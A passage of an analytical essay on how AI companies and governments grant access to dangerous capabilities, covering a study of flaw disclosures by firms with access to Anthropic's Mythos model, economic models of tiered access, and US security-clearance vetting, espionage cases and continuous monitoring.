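Here *N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, the month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms, and *β* measures the change for firms with access. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that previously averaged 29. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

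The number of high-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. Flaws that require understanding what the software is meant to do rose about as much as those a simple crash can reveal. The increase came from flaws published within three months of being logged, so the firms were not just publishing old reports.

Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as security companies, chip makers and banks. This showed a rise of about 40%, which is smaller than in the main comparison and has weaker statistical support. The comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. Most of the increase in the main comparison came after May, so the shorter period may explain part of the difference.

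It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which is the clearest sign that the model helped. But these flaws account for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credits in 2024, although independent researchers did not have the model. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other partners. Others may have aimed better public AI tools at famous products, which would have raised disclosures even without Glasswing.

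Established outside researchers behaved differently from the newcomers. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and found that those who had worked only on the 13 firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products, relative to researchers who had not worked on them. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. If they switched to other firms' products because Mythos was finding the flaws first, firms without access to Mythos also benefited. However, their reports on the 13 firms' products may already have been declining before the launch.

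Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers, who can also read the announcements. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. But the number exploited did not clearly change relative to the 26 other firms. Across the 13 firms, the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share fell because the firms published more flaws, so the study does not show that Mythos prevented attacks. Because exploitation is rare, Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

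The firms fixed the reported flaws that became public as quickly as before, but many had not become public. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Mosk cites a British government evaluation that put the leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, attackers will have similar tools well before defenders have worked through the backlog.

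The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the 13 firms for their importance, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese firms. China has its own disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that they changed around the launch. The Chinese firms also had domestic AI models, so the main estimate compares Mythos with weaker tools. A published fix protects only the people who install it, and the study has no data on who did.

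Even so, it gives a rough measure of the harm from a false refusal. Without the model for six months, a large and reliable software maker would have disclosed about 70 fewer flaws on the smaller estimate and about 216 fewer on the larger one. The drop would presumably have been much smaller for a small firm.

The study does not help to choose between tiers and graduated access, because all 13 firms had the same kind of grant and no firm's access grew or shrank as evidence came in. It also does not measure false grants, because it tracks how attackers used published flaws, not whether a recipient misused the model.

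### Who chooses the recipients

Glasswing's launch partners are all headquartered in the United States, and Mosk points out that the restriction works like an export control even though a private company set it. If the strongest models keep going first to selected firms in selected countries, the safety of other countries' software will depend partly on a foreign company's decisions.

Outsiders can see only some of the criteria behind those decisions. In October Anthropic listed some of the factors it considers, including whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It did not explain how much each factor counts. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate far more easily than an unknown researcher.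 OpenAI also sells a security tool, so it may have to judge applications from competitors.

The companies can reply that they know their models best and that publishing every criterion would help impostors, though Anthropic does publish a fairly exact list of evidence for its Red Team tier. Government-approved customer lists would instead make officials responsible for choosing the customers, but a firm in Brazil might not consider American officials any more neutral than an American company.

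As a more modest improvement, both companies could publish how many applicants they refuse at each tier, along with the applicants' countries and sizes and the broad reasons for refusal. This would let outsiders see whether small firms and foreign researchers are refused more often, while revealing little to an impostor.

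## How much is lost by using only a few levels

Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's three levels give everyone at the same level the same access. A recipient who could safely use slightly more than their level allows gets too little access, and one who is slightly too risky for it gets too much. The size of this loss depends mainly on how steeply harm rises with access.

### A model of partial access

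Let *a* be a recipient's access, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything). The scale follows the benefit, so access of 0.25 brings a quarter of the benefit of full access. As before, *B* is the benefit of full access, *H* is the harm it does in unreliable hands, and *p* is the chance that the recipient is unreliable. The net value of access is

*V*(*a*) = *B* × *a* − *p* × *H* × *a*^*k*

This counts the benefit even when the recipient is unreliable, which simplifies the calculation and makes little difference when *H* is much larger than *B*. The exponent *k* determines how harm grows.

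If *k* = 1, each increase in access adds the same harm. For example, a contractor might hold 100 unrelated files, any of which would do the same damage if it leaked. The value is then (*B* − *pH*) × *a*, so if one file is worth sharing, all of them are. The grantor should give full access when *p* is below *B*/*H* and none when it is above, and intermediate levels are useless. They are also useless when *k* is below 1, when the first bit of access does most of the harm.

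If *k* = 2, doubling access quadruples the harm. This could happen when files are dangerous in combination, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of files. An extra bit of access is now worth *B* − 2*pHa*, which falls to zero at

*a* = *B*/(2*pH*)

That is the best level, unless it exceeds 1, in which case the recipient should have full access. A recipient who is twice as risky should get half as much access.

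Suppose *B* = 1, *H* = 100 and *k* = 2, and four recipients have 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% chances of being unreliable. Their ideal access levels are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The table shows what each recipient's access is worth if the grantor knows these chances and picks the best level on offer.

| Levels on offer | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | Total | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.925 | 100% |
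| 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 54% |
| 0, 0.25 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8125 | 88% |
| 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.8625 | 93% |

A yes-or-no rule loses almost half the value, and adding one intermediate level recovers most of that loss. A second intermediate level adds much less, because it helps only the riskiest recipient, who should get little access anyway.

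The yes-or-no rule does so badly partly because "yes" means full access. If "yes" meant access of 0.43, the first three recipients would qualify and the total would rise to 0.643, or 70% of the ideal. Even without vetting, a grantor could give all four recipients access of 0.24 for a total of 0.47, nearly as much as choosing perfectly between full access and none.

### Why small misfits cost so little

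With *k* = 2, giving a recipient the wrong level of access loses value equal to *pH* times the square of the distance from the ideal level. Access 10% above or below the ideal therefore loses 1% of the value of ideal access. An error of 50% loses 25%, and giving twice the ideal level loses all of it.

Each recipient should therefore get the nearest level on offer. The best place for a level is the average of its users' ideal levels, with riskier users given more weight because a poor fit loses more value in their case. In the example, levels of 0, 0.14, 0.5 and 1 would capture 97% of the ideal value, compared with 93% for the four levels in the table. Moving two levels gains about three fifths as much value as adding the fourth level did.

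Economists found a similar pattern when they studied electricity shortages. Ideally, a supplier short of power would rank every customer individually and cut off those who need power least first. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) found that several classes of customer are enough for most of the gain. *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (Wilson, 1989) showed that the loss from using *n* classes shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*², so doubling the number of classes cuts the loss to about a quarter.

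*Mechanism Design with Limited Information* (Bergemann, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof of the same pattern for a seller who offers *n* quantities of a good. As in the access model with *k* = 2, the loss grows with the square of the misfit. The buyers' ideal quantities run from 0 to 1. The seller divides this range into *n* bands of width 1/*n* and offers the average ideal quantity in each. The variance within a band is at most 1/(4*n*²), and the loss is half the variance, so it can't exceed 1/(8*n*²).

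Much the same argument works here, although the recipients differ in risk, whereas the buyers differ in how much they benefit. If levels run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/*n*, every recipient's level is within half a step of their ideal level, so no recipient's loss exceeds *pH*/(4*n*²).

### What two classes can guarantee

Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren (2008) point out in *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information* that a loss proportional to 1/*n*² could still be large when *n* is only two or three. McAfee (2002) deals with the case of two classes in *Coarse Matching*. In this model, each customer places a value on electricity, each place in the queue has a chance of receiving it, and the benefit of a match is the product of the two. The worst option considered is to match at random. The best is to match the customer with the highest value to the place with the highest chance, and so on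 down the line. Splitting customers and places into "above average" and "below average" secures at least half of the gain from random matching to the best matching.

The guarantee holds if the customers' values and the places' chances both meet two conditions. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group at or below *x*, and *f*(*x*) its density at *x*. Then *F*/*f* must rise with *x*, and (1 − *F*)/*f* must fall. McAfee explains the second condition with a light bulb that becomes more likely to fail in the next minute as it ages. In practice, extreme cases must become rare quickly. An even spread and a bell curve both meet the conditions, and two classes do better than the guaranteed half for each.

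Engineers do a similar calculation when they round a signal to a few values. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) gives the best placement of levels for a bell curve. The next table combines those results with the formula from Bergemann and colleagues for an even spread. It shows how much of the gain from individual levels, compared with one level for everyone, a grantor would capture with only a few levels. It leaves out the extra weight that riskier recipients should have.

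| Number of levels | Ideal levels evenly spread | Ideal levels on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% |
| 6 | 97% | 94% |

Hoppe and colleagues show that under McAfee's conditions two classes also achieve at least three quarters of the *total* value of perfect matching. That figure is less useful for dangerous capabilities because, unlike electricity, which does some good even when allocated at random, an exploit-writing model handed out that way could easily do more harm than good.

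Extra levels also cost money, since each needs its own rules, forms and trained staff. If the loss with *n* levels is *L*/*n*² and each level costs *c* to run, the total cost is lowest when *n* is the cube root of 2*L*/*c*. When *L* is 100 times *c*, the best number is about six. Making levels eight times cheaper to run would only double that number. Cheaper vetting would therefore justify a few more levels, but hardly a continuous scale.

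Who belongs at each level may matter more than the number of levels. *Coverage, Coarseness, and Classification*, a study of queues in which customers pay for priority, found that two levels are enough whether the operator seeks revenue or the public good, but that the two kinds of operator would disagree about which customers to put in the upper level. Similarly, a company that sells access to a model might choose its tiers well and still admit too many large customers to the top one.

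### When the possible harm is catastrophic

McAfee's conditions fail when a few cases are far more extreme than the rest. Most misuse of an exploit-writing model might cost its victims thousands of dollars, while one rare case costs billions. An "above average" class would group moderately serious cases with ruinous ones. In McAfee's example of such heavy tails, the chance of an extreme case falls with roughly the 2.5th power of its size, and two classes split at the average secure only 17% of the gain. As the tails get heavier, that share falls towards zero, even if the grantor puts the dividing line in the best place.

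This is less alarming for access than it sounds, because a grantor can refuse a recipient, whereas the electricity model gives every place in the queue to someone. Suppose a fifth recipient with a 50% chance of being unreliable joins the other four. The ideal level for this recipient is 0.01, worth 0.005, so refusing loses almost nothing. Mistakenly setting the level at 0.25 would cause an expected net harm of about 2.9, more than three times the value of ideal access for the other four.

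If every recipient could do harm of 10,000 with full access, instead of 100, the four ideal levels would fall to between 0.001 and 0.01, and together would be worth only about 0.009. A grantor offering only 0, 0.25 and 1 should then refuse all four recipients, and would lose only that 0.009. Using only a few levels therefore loses little value for the most dangerous capabilities, as long as one level is zero and the grantor is willing to use it.

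Both calculations use averages. A grantor that could not survive one catastrophe would want to give less access than they suggest, and the two-class guarantee does not cover that risk.

### Harm that jumps

So far harm has grown smoothly with access, but half an exploit may be useless to a thief. Suppose access does no harm below some point *c* and the full harm *H* above it. More access is always better below *c*. Above *c*, more access adds no further harm, so the grantor might as well give everything. The only sensible choices are therefore a level just below *c* and full access, and full access is better only when *p* is below *B*(1 − *c*)/*H*.

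If the jump is at 0.6, the limit is 0.4%, and none of the four recipients qualifies for full access. All four should get just under 0.6, for a total of about 2.4. The earlier levels of 0, 0.25 and 1 would give only 1.25, or 52% of the ideal, compared with 88% when harm grew smoothly. The cut-off should be just below the jump, because a level at 0.61 would be useless for most of the recipients. Even the one with a 1% chance of being unreliable would be expected to do net harm there.

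In such cases a few levels can be the best possible design. *Two-Sided Screening in Quality-Differentiated Markets* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which a finite menu is best in a related pricing problem. In its example, two quality levels and the option of buying nothing produce as much welfare as any menu could.

Real attacks usually fall between a smooth curve and a jump, because they need several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a recipient with access *a* has an independent chance *a* of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is *a*⁵, so *k* = 5. The ideal levels for the four recipients are 0.80, 0.67, 0.56 and 0.45, much closer together than before. One level of 0.55 for everybody would capture 90% of the ideal value, compared with 51% for the best single level when *k* = 2. A choice between full access and none would capture only 25%. Steeper harm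 therefore reduces the need for many levels but makes their placement more important.

Hacking has several such steps. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploit primitives, the building blocks of an attack, from complete attack chains. Mythos Preview could both make primitives and combine them, which worried these Anthropic researchers more than anything else about the model. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Its few browser exploits worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the protections in modern browsers.

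Those findings suggest a cut-off between finding flaws and writing complete exploits, roughly where both companies have put one. But models can cross that line quickly. In an Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also reported a separate test in which it gave Mythos Preview 21 recent security fixes for the core of Windows, and the model built eight complete exploit chains that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. A tier that allows "the standard model" could therefore start giving users a model that can write complete exploits when the company updates it, even if nobody edits the tier's rules.

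The jump also comes earlier for some recipients than for others. In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview got partway on 29 more attempts, controlling some of the processor's internal values but not producing a working exploit. A beginner could do little with that, but an expert might be able to finish the exploit. Peter Williams, who ran a company full of exploit writers, could presumably have done a lot with unfinished parts. Even with a complete exploit, as Anthropic notes, an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so the same tool could be all that one group still needs and useless to another.

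A grantor that is unsure where the jump is should put the level at the low end of the plausible range. Suppose the jump is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Raising access from 0.55 to 0.56 adds 0.01 to the benefit but has a 10% chance of crossing the jump. Even for the most reliable of the four recipients, this adds 0.05 to the expected harm, which is five times the added benefit.

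### Levels finer than the estimate

All these calculations assume that the grantor knows *p*. In practice, the grantor has only an estimate, which may be poor even after it has been updated on evidence. Adding more access levels does not improve that estimate.

Suppose a recipient's score corresponds to a 2% chance of being unreliable, but the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. The average is 2.5%, so with *k* = 2 the best level is 0.2, worth 0.100. If the grantor only offers 0.25, access is worth 0.094, so a custom level would add about 0.006. Finding out whether the true chance is 1% or 4% would raise the average value to 0.156, a gain of 0.056. In this case better information is worth nine times as much as a better-fitting level, so a grantor with money for only one should spend it on vetting.

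There is good evidence on how finely people can judge probabilities, though it comes from world politics. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which 1,832 people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test. The researchers rounded the forecasts to a few equally wide bands and measured how much accuracy was lost, using the average squared error.

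| Forecasters | 2 bands | 3 bands | 7 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% worse | 12% worse | 1.9% worse |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% worse | 5.9% worse | 0.5% worse |
| The top 2% ("superforecasters") | 562% worse | 236% worse | 40% worse |

When researchers rounded forecasts to seven bands, most people lost almost no accuracy, but the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, lost a lot. Their average percentage loss was large partly because their errors were so small to begin with, and partly because a few questions pulled it up. Their median loss was 10%. Even so, fine distinctions were worth keeping when good forecasters made them.

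Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, warns against reading too much into the small losses. A test that fails to show that rounding made forecasts worse does not show that rounding was harmless, and there is seldom a good reason to expect discarding detail to help. This is a fair argument for recording estimates in full, but a weaker one for finer levels of access, since each level takes resources to run, unlike an extra decimal place.

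Grantors of dangerous capabilities may be closer to the untrained forecasters than to the best ones. The tournament's questions closed within months, so forecasters could check their accuracy, whereas a grantor sees few proven thefts and may wait years for one. The access decision also depends on distinguishing 0.5% from 5%, and the tournament had few equivalents of that distinction. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to the middle of the band increased superforecasters' errors by 86% on average, but typical forecasters' errors by only 3.4%. On the median question, it made the typical forecasters slightly more accurate.

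Bands of equal width are a poor fit for access. With seven of them, all four recipients in the worked example would fall in the lowest, although the ideal access for the safest is ten times that for the riskiest. Because the ideal level is inversely proportional to *p*, each band should be wider than the one below it by a constant factor, as in 0.5–1%, 1–2%, 2–4% and 4–8%. A grantor whose estimates are often wrong by a factor of two would gain little from narrower bands.

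## How quickly each design notices that a recipient has changed

A grantor will go on trusting a changed recipient for longer if it checks less often or if each check is less likely to reveal the change.

### A model of drift

Suppose a grantor checks each recipient every *T* years, and each check has a chance *d* of catching someone who has become unreliable. The change is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the next check is on average *T*/2 years away. If that check misses the change, the recipient goes undetected for another *T* years. Catching someone takes 1/*d* checks on average, which adds 1/*d* − 1 full intervals to the first wait. The mean time undetected is therefore

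*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If recipients are checked every five years and each check catches half of those that have changed, a change goes unnoticed for 7.5 years on average. The first check catches half of them, an average of two and a half years after the change, but one in eight remains undetected after three checks.

Under continuous monitoring, the grantor might notice the change on any day. If it detects changes at an average rate of *m* per year, the mean time undetected is 1/*m* years. When *m* = 1, the mean is one year, and about 5% of changed recipients go undetected for more than three years.

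| How the grantor checks | Mean time undetected |
|---|---|
| Every 10 years, catching half | 15 years |
| Every 5 years, catching half | 7.5 years |
| Every 5 years, catching everyone | 2.5 years |
| Every year, catching half | 1.5 years |
| Continuously, *m* = 1 | 1 year |
| Continuously, *m* = 0.1 | 10 years |

The last row shows that "continuous" checks can still be slow to detect changes that don't appear in the records they search. For example, a nightly computer search of court records will be slow to find a spy who never goes to court.

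Neither formula includes the number of access levels. As with the Defense Department's contractor scores, a fine scale is no help without fresh evidence.

Earned access is particularly weak here because a grantor that trusts people for their record may watch them less as the record grows. Suppose the grantor takes three months on average to notice a change in a newcomer, but 7.5 years to notice one in an established recipient with ten times the access. The established recipient can then misuse ten times as much access for 30 times as long before the grantor notices.

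### From reinvestigations to continuous vetting

The US clearance system has recently switched from periodic checks to continuous ones. *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (Federal Times, 2021) reports that the Defense Department used to repeat background checks on roughly 4 million people every five to ten years. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for cleared workers, cites a 2017 guide that gave intervals of ten years for Secret clearances and six for Top Secret. Officials had lengthened both intervals because of a backlog.

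Between checks, the government relied on people to report such things as their own arrests, foreign travel and lawsuits over money. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said that people forgot to do so. Some people presumably also withheld this information deliberately.

Continuous vetting, the automated checks introduced by the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, alerts officials to anything new in people's records. By October 2021 it covered everyone with a Defense Department clearance. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports an example from the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the system. An alert revealed that a clearance holder was wanted for attempted murder over an incident the previous day, and police then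 made an arrest. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. This is one case chosen by the director, and an employer might well have heard about an attempted murder some other way.

There is also an official average. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret jobs, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. The figures appear in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last quarter of 2025. (The council oversees the reform.)

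These figures seem plausible under the drift model. Checks every six years that missed nothing would find a problem after three years on average, and checks every ten years that each caught five people in six would take seven years. But DCSA can count only the problems it found, so the estimate leaves out people who changed without creating a record.

The same report gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people in the system each quarter, or between four and five a year. An actionable alert is information that officials did not already have and need to review. It may be about a serious crime or an unpaid bill.

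DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors must still fill in a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

### From an alert to a decision

An alert has no effect until someone acts on it, and the government knows much less about how long that takes. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) audited the data that seven agencies had to report to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. Together, the agencies were responsible for more than 90% of people with clearances. None of the figures for the average time to decide on an alert were both accurate and complete. Of the figures for how long it took to remove someone's access after a confirmed alert, 86% were inaccurate or incomplete.

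The government can therefore estimate how much sooner it learns of a problem, but not how much sooner the person loses access. If an alert comes a year after the person changes and the government takes another year to decide, the undetected time in the model is only half of the real exposure.

There are signs of such waits. Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, told Congress that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*). Jones estimated from the bars on an official chart that the number had fallen to around 50,000 a quarter by early 2026. The council did not explain the drop.

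The number of alerts waiting for a follow-up investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The investigators who work on these alerts also handle new applicants, so more monitoring of existing recipients can delay new admissions.

The Department of Homeland Security reported a much shorter wait, an average of 13 days to review each of more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). That one department had more alerts than the council counts for the whole government, so the two must be counting different things. Because Homeland Security rated 92% of its alerts low risk and 2% high risk, the average does not show how long the serious ones took.

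The technology is also behind schedule. Continuous vetting still runs on old computer systems, because the replacement that the Defense Department expected in 2019 is now due in fiscal 2027. Czyz reported that a third of the agencies GAO surveyed blamed the delays for disrupting continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, and does not expect the full version of continuous vetting until fiscal 2028.

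Agencies mostly like what they have so far. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) surveyed 45 of them, and they named up-to-date information about staff as the reform's main benefit. About half said they had become better at managing risk when taking on new people, and 9% said they had become worse. These are opinions, and the question about risk covered new staff, while continuous vetting mainly concerns existing staff.

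ODNI has been slow to fix the problems that auditors pointed out. Between May 2025 and July 2026, it carried out one of GAO's 14 priority recommendations, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The report still lists vetting among the areas that need urgent attention.

### What American spies had in common

Few people with clearances become spies, but those who do are the ones the system most needs to notice. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, most of whom held a clearance when they began.

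| When they began | Held a clearance | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 9 |

About two thirds of the offenders had already passed the government's checks. The share fell to 55% in the latest period, partly because prosecutors brought more cases over leaks, illegal exports and work for foreign governments.

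Vetting is also somewhat relevant to the 62 people without a clearance. Of these, 22 relied on an accomplice who either had access or remembered secrets from an earlier job, and ten relied on their own memories. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote out secrets from memory for an undercover FBI agent about a year after he left the service. A system that monitors only current clearance holders would no longer have covered him.

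Some people who spy after getting a clearance have not changed since they were cleared. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, had agreed to work for Cuban intelligence before she began her government career, so the government's mistake was clearing her at all. She then spied for 17 years despite whatever checks she faced.

Jim Nicholson is a better example of drift. He joined the CIA in the 1980s, became a station chief and trained new officers. In June 1994 he began selling secrets to Russia, which he blamed on a bitter and costly divorce. He failed a routine polygraph test 16 months later, and investigators began looking into his travel and finances. Herbig writes that he kept selling secrets until his arrest in November 1996, 13 months after the test, so the delay after the test was nearly as long as the delay before it. Investigators may have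 wanted more evidence before arresting him.

Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he began giving her classified information. The rules required him to report the relationship. He reported a foreign contact but changed her name to a man's.

Divorces, love affairs and grievances at work recur in these stories, but they are too common to be good warning signs. In the latest group, 15% of those whose marital status Herbig could establish were separated or divorced when they began, compared with 6% in the earliest group. Herbig attributes the rise to a similar trend in American society.

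The latest group was also older, with half at least 40 when they started, up from about a quarter in the earliest group. Herbig does not compare them with clearance holders of the same age who stayed honest, so this does not prove that older employees are riskier. It is still a reason not to relax monitoring just because someone has had a long career.

Checks of financial records would have missed many of these people. In the latest group, 68% received no payment, partly because the FBI caught some before they could sell anything and partly because others did not want money. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for 30 years because they admired its revolution, and their comfortable life was consistent with Kendall's family wealth.

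### Why an occasional interview may still be worth having

Those cases suggest a problem with relying on records alone. Suppose 60% of people who become unreliable leave a trace that continuous vetting finds after a year on average, and the other 40% leave none. Suppose also that an investigation with interviews takes place every five years and has a 50% chance of catching each unreliable person, whether or not they left a trace.

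| Share still undetected | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous vetting only | 40% | 40% |
| Periodic investigation only | 50% | 25% |
| Both | 20% | 10% |

Continuous vetting catches most people sooner, but never catches those who leave no trace. The periodic investigation overtakes it by the second round.

This illustration overstates how much interviews catch, because someone who can deceive one investigator will probably deceive the next. Cuban intelligence had Montes practise for polygraphs during her training. Still, the DCSA questionnaire that replaced reinvestigations for contractors depends on people's honesty, and Bishop lied on his forms. The government could still fully investigate a random sample of Top Secret holders each year. That would be much cheaper than the old system and would help measure how many problems the automated checks miss.

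AI companies that host their own models have an advantage over DCSA because they can monitor how recipients use their access as well as what happens in recipients' lives.

### Pathogens and nuclear material

The United States also vets people who work with select agents, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. The FBI checks these people against criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records, and an approval lasts at most three years. If checks took place every three years and each caught half of those who had become unreliable, an unreliable person would go undetected for an average of 4.5 years.

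Congress introduced these checks after somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*, the Justice Department identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

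A federal judge later authorised a panel of experts to study Ivins's mental health. The panel concluded that problems going back decades should have disqualified him, Lawfare reported. The evidence was "readily available in the medical record", according to a passage quoted by Good Morning America, but nobody had followed it up. Even the FBI, which had suspected him since 2004, did not question the people who treated him until he was hospitalised against his will in July 2008, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*.

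The panel was judging Ivins in hindsight, and many people with similar medical histories never hurt anyone. But if the panel was right, more frequent checks would have helped little unless they covered different evidence. Suppose a check that ignores medical records has a 5% chance of catching someone like Ivins. If the check is run every five years, catching such a person would take 97.5 years on average. Running it every year would cut the average to 19.5 years, but keeping the five-year interval and raising the chance to 50% would cut it to 7.5 years.

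The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons and the materials for them, uses a wider range of evidence. Supervisors, medical staff and security officials review each person every year. Participants take random drug and alcohol tests and must report colleagues' worrying behaviour. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take them off the work immediately, before officials finish investigating. This limits the delay between an alert and a decision, a delay that GAO could not measure for clearances.

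The programme is meant to catch drunkenness, illness and exhaustion as well as treachery, so its removal rate is hard to interpret. If such a programme removed 4% of its 10,000 staff in a year, perhaps one of those 400 people would have stolen something. If the rate fell to 1% the next year, the staff might have become healthier or better at hiding their problems. A temporary removal for a course of medicine would also count the same as a permanent one for theft, unless the programme reported them separately.

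### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring everyone produces many false alarms when few people have changed. Suppose a million people hold access and 1,000 of them become unreliable in a year. If monitoring flags all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people, about 91% of the 10,990 flags are false.

To make half of the flags correct, the grantor would have to cut the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1%. Better detection can't help, because the system already catches every recipient who has changed.

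The grantor could instead use the flag only as a reason to look more closely. Suppose reviewers correctly clear 95% of the reliable people and correctly confirm 95% of the unreliable ones. About 1,450 people would remain flagged, of whom 950 are unreliable, and another 50 unreliable people would be wrongly cleared. If each of the 10,990 reviews takes 20 hours, the grantor needs roughly 120 full-time reviewers.

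Spies are much rarer than this example assumes. Herbig's 138 offenders with clearances average about two a year, out of a cleared workforce of several million in recent decades. If one person in a million became a spy each year, the same system would produce nearly 10,000 false flags for each spy. Many spies must have escaped notice, but even if there were ten times as many spies, the ratio would still be about a thousand to one.

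Continuous vetting has an easier task, because it also checks for debts, arrests and other problems that matter even if they never lead to espionage. Most alerts are probably accurate, because the arrest or debt is real, and they are false alarms only if an official treats the person as a likely traitor.

Even a correct alert can hurt someone who has done nothing seriously wrong. According to Jamison, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs. In GAO's survey, an estimated 35% of contractors also had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert.

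### Privacy and the fear of asking for help

The panel on Ivins recommended requiring anyone who wants a clearance to agree to the release of their medical records, according to The Washington Times (2011). This would address the failure the panel had found, but it could also discourage people from seeing a doctor.

Suppose 1,000 recipients have a serious mental illness, and 600 of them are in treatment. Each year 0.5% of those in treatment and 2% of the others become dangerous. That makes 3 + 8 = 11 people, none of whom the grantor notices. Now suppose the grantor gets everyone's medical records and can use them to catch every dangerous person who is in treatment. Only the 8 untreated people go unnoticed. But if 150 of the 600 stop treatment to protect their jobs, 550 people will be untreated and 11 of them will become dangerous, so the grantor will miss as many as it did without the records.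 If more than a quarter of those in treatment stop, the grantor will miss more dangerous people than it did without the records.

These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because people who avoid treatment for this reason have an incentive to hide it. ODNI's guidelines are meant to reduce the fear by forbidding adjudicators to count counselling alone against anyone, but an employee may not trust that assurance enough to risk a career. A grantor could limit the damage by asking a clinician only whether the patient has a condition that makes them unsafe for this work, without seeing the rest of the file.

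Collecting more information also gives thieves more to steal. Czyz noted that breaches at the federal personnel office in 2015 compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. A foreign intelligence service could search such files for people with debts, secrets or relatives abroad. Continuous vetting would make the files more useful to a thief by keeping them up to date.

### Faster checks with fewer tiers

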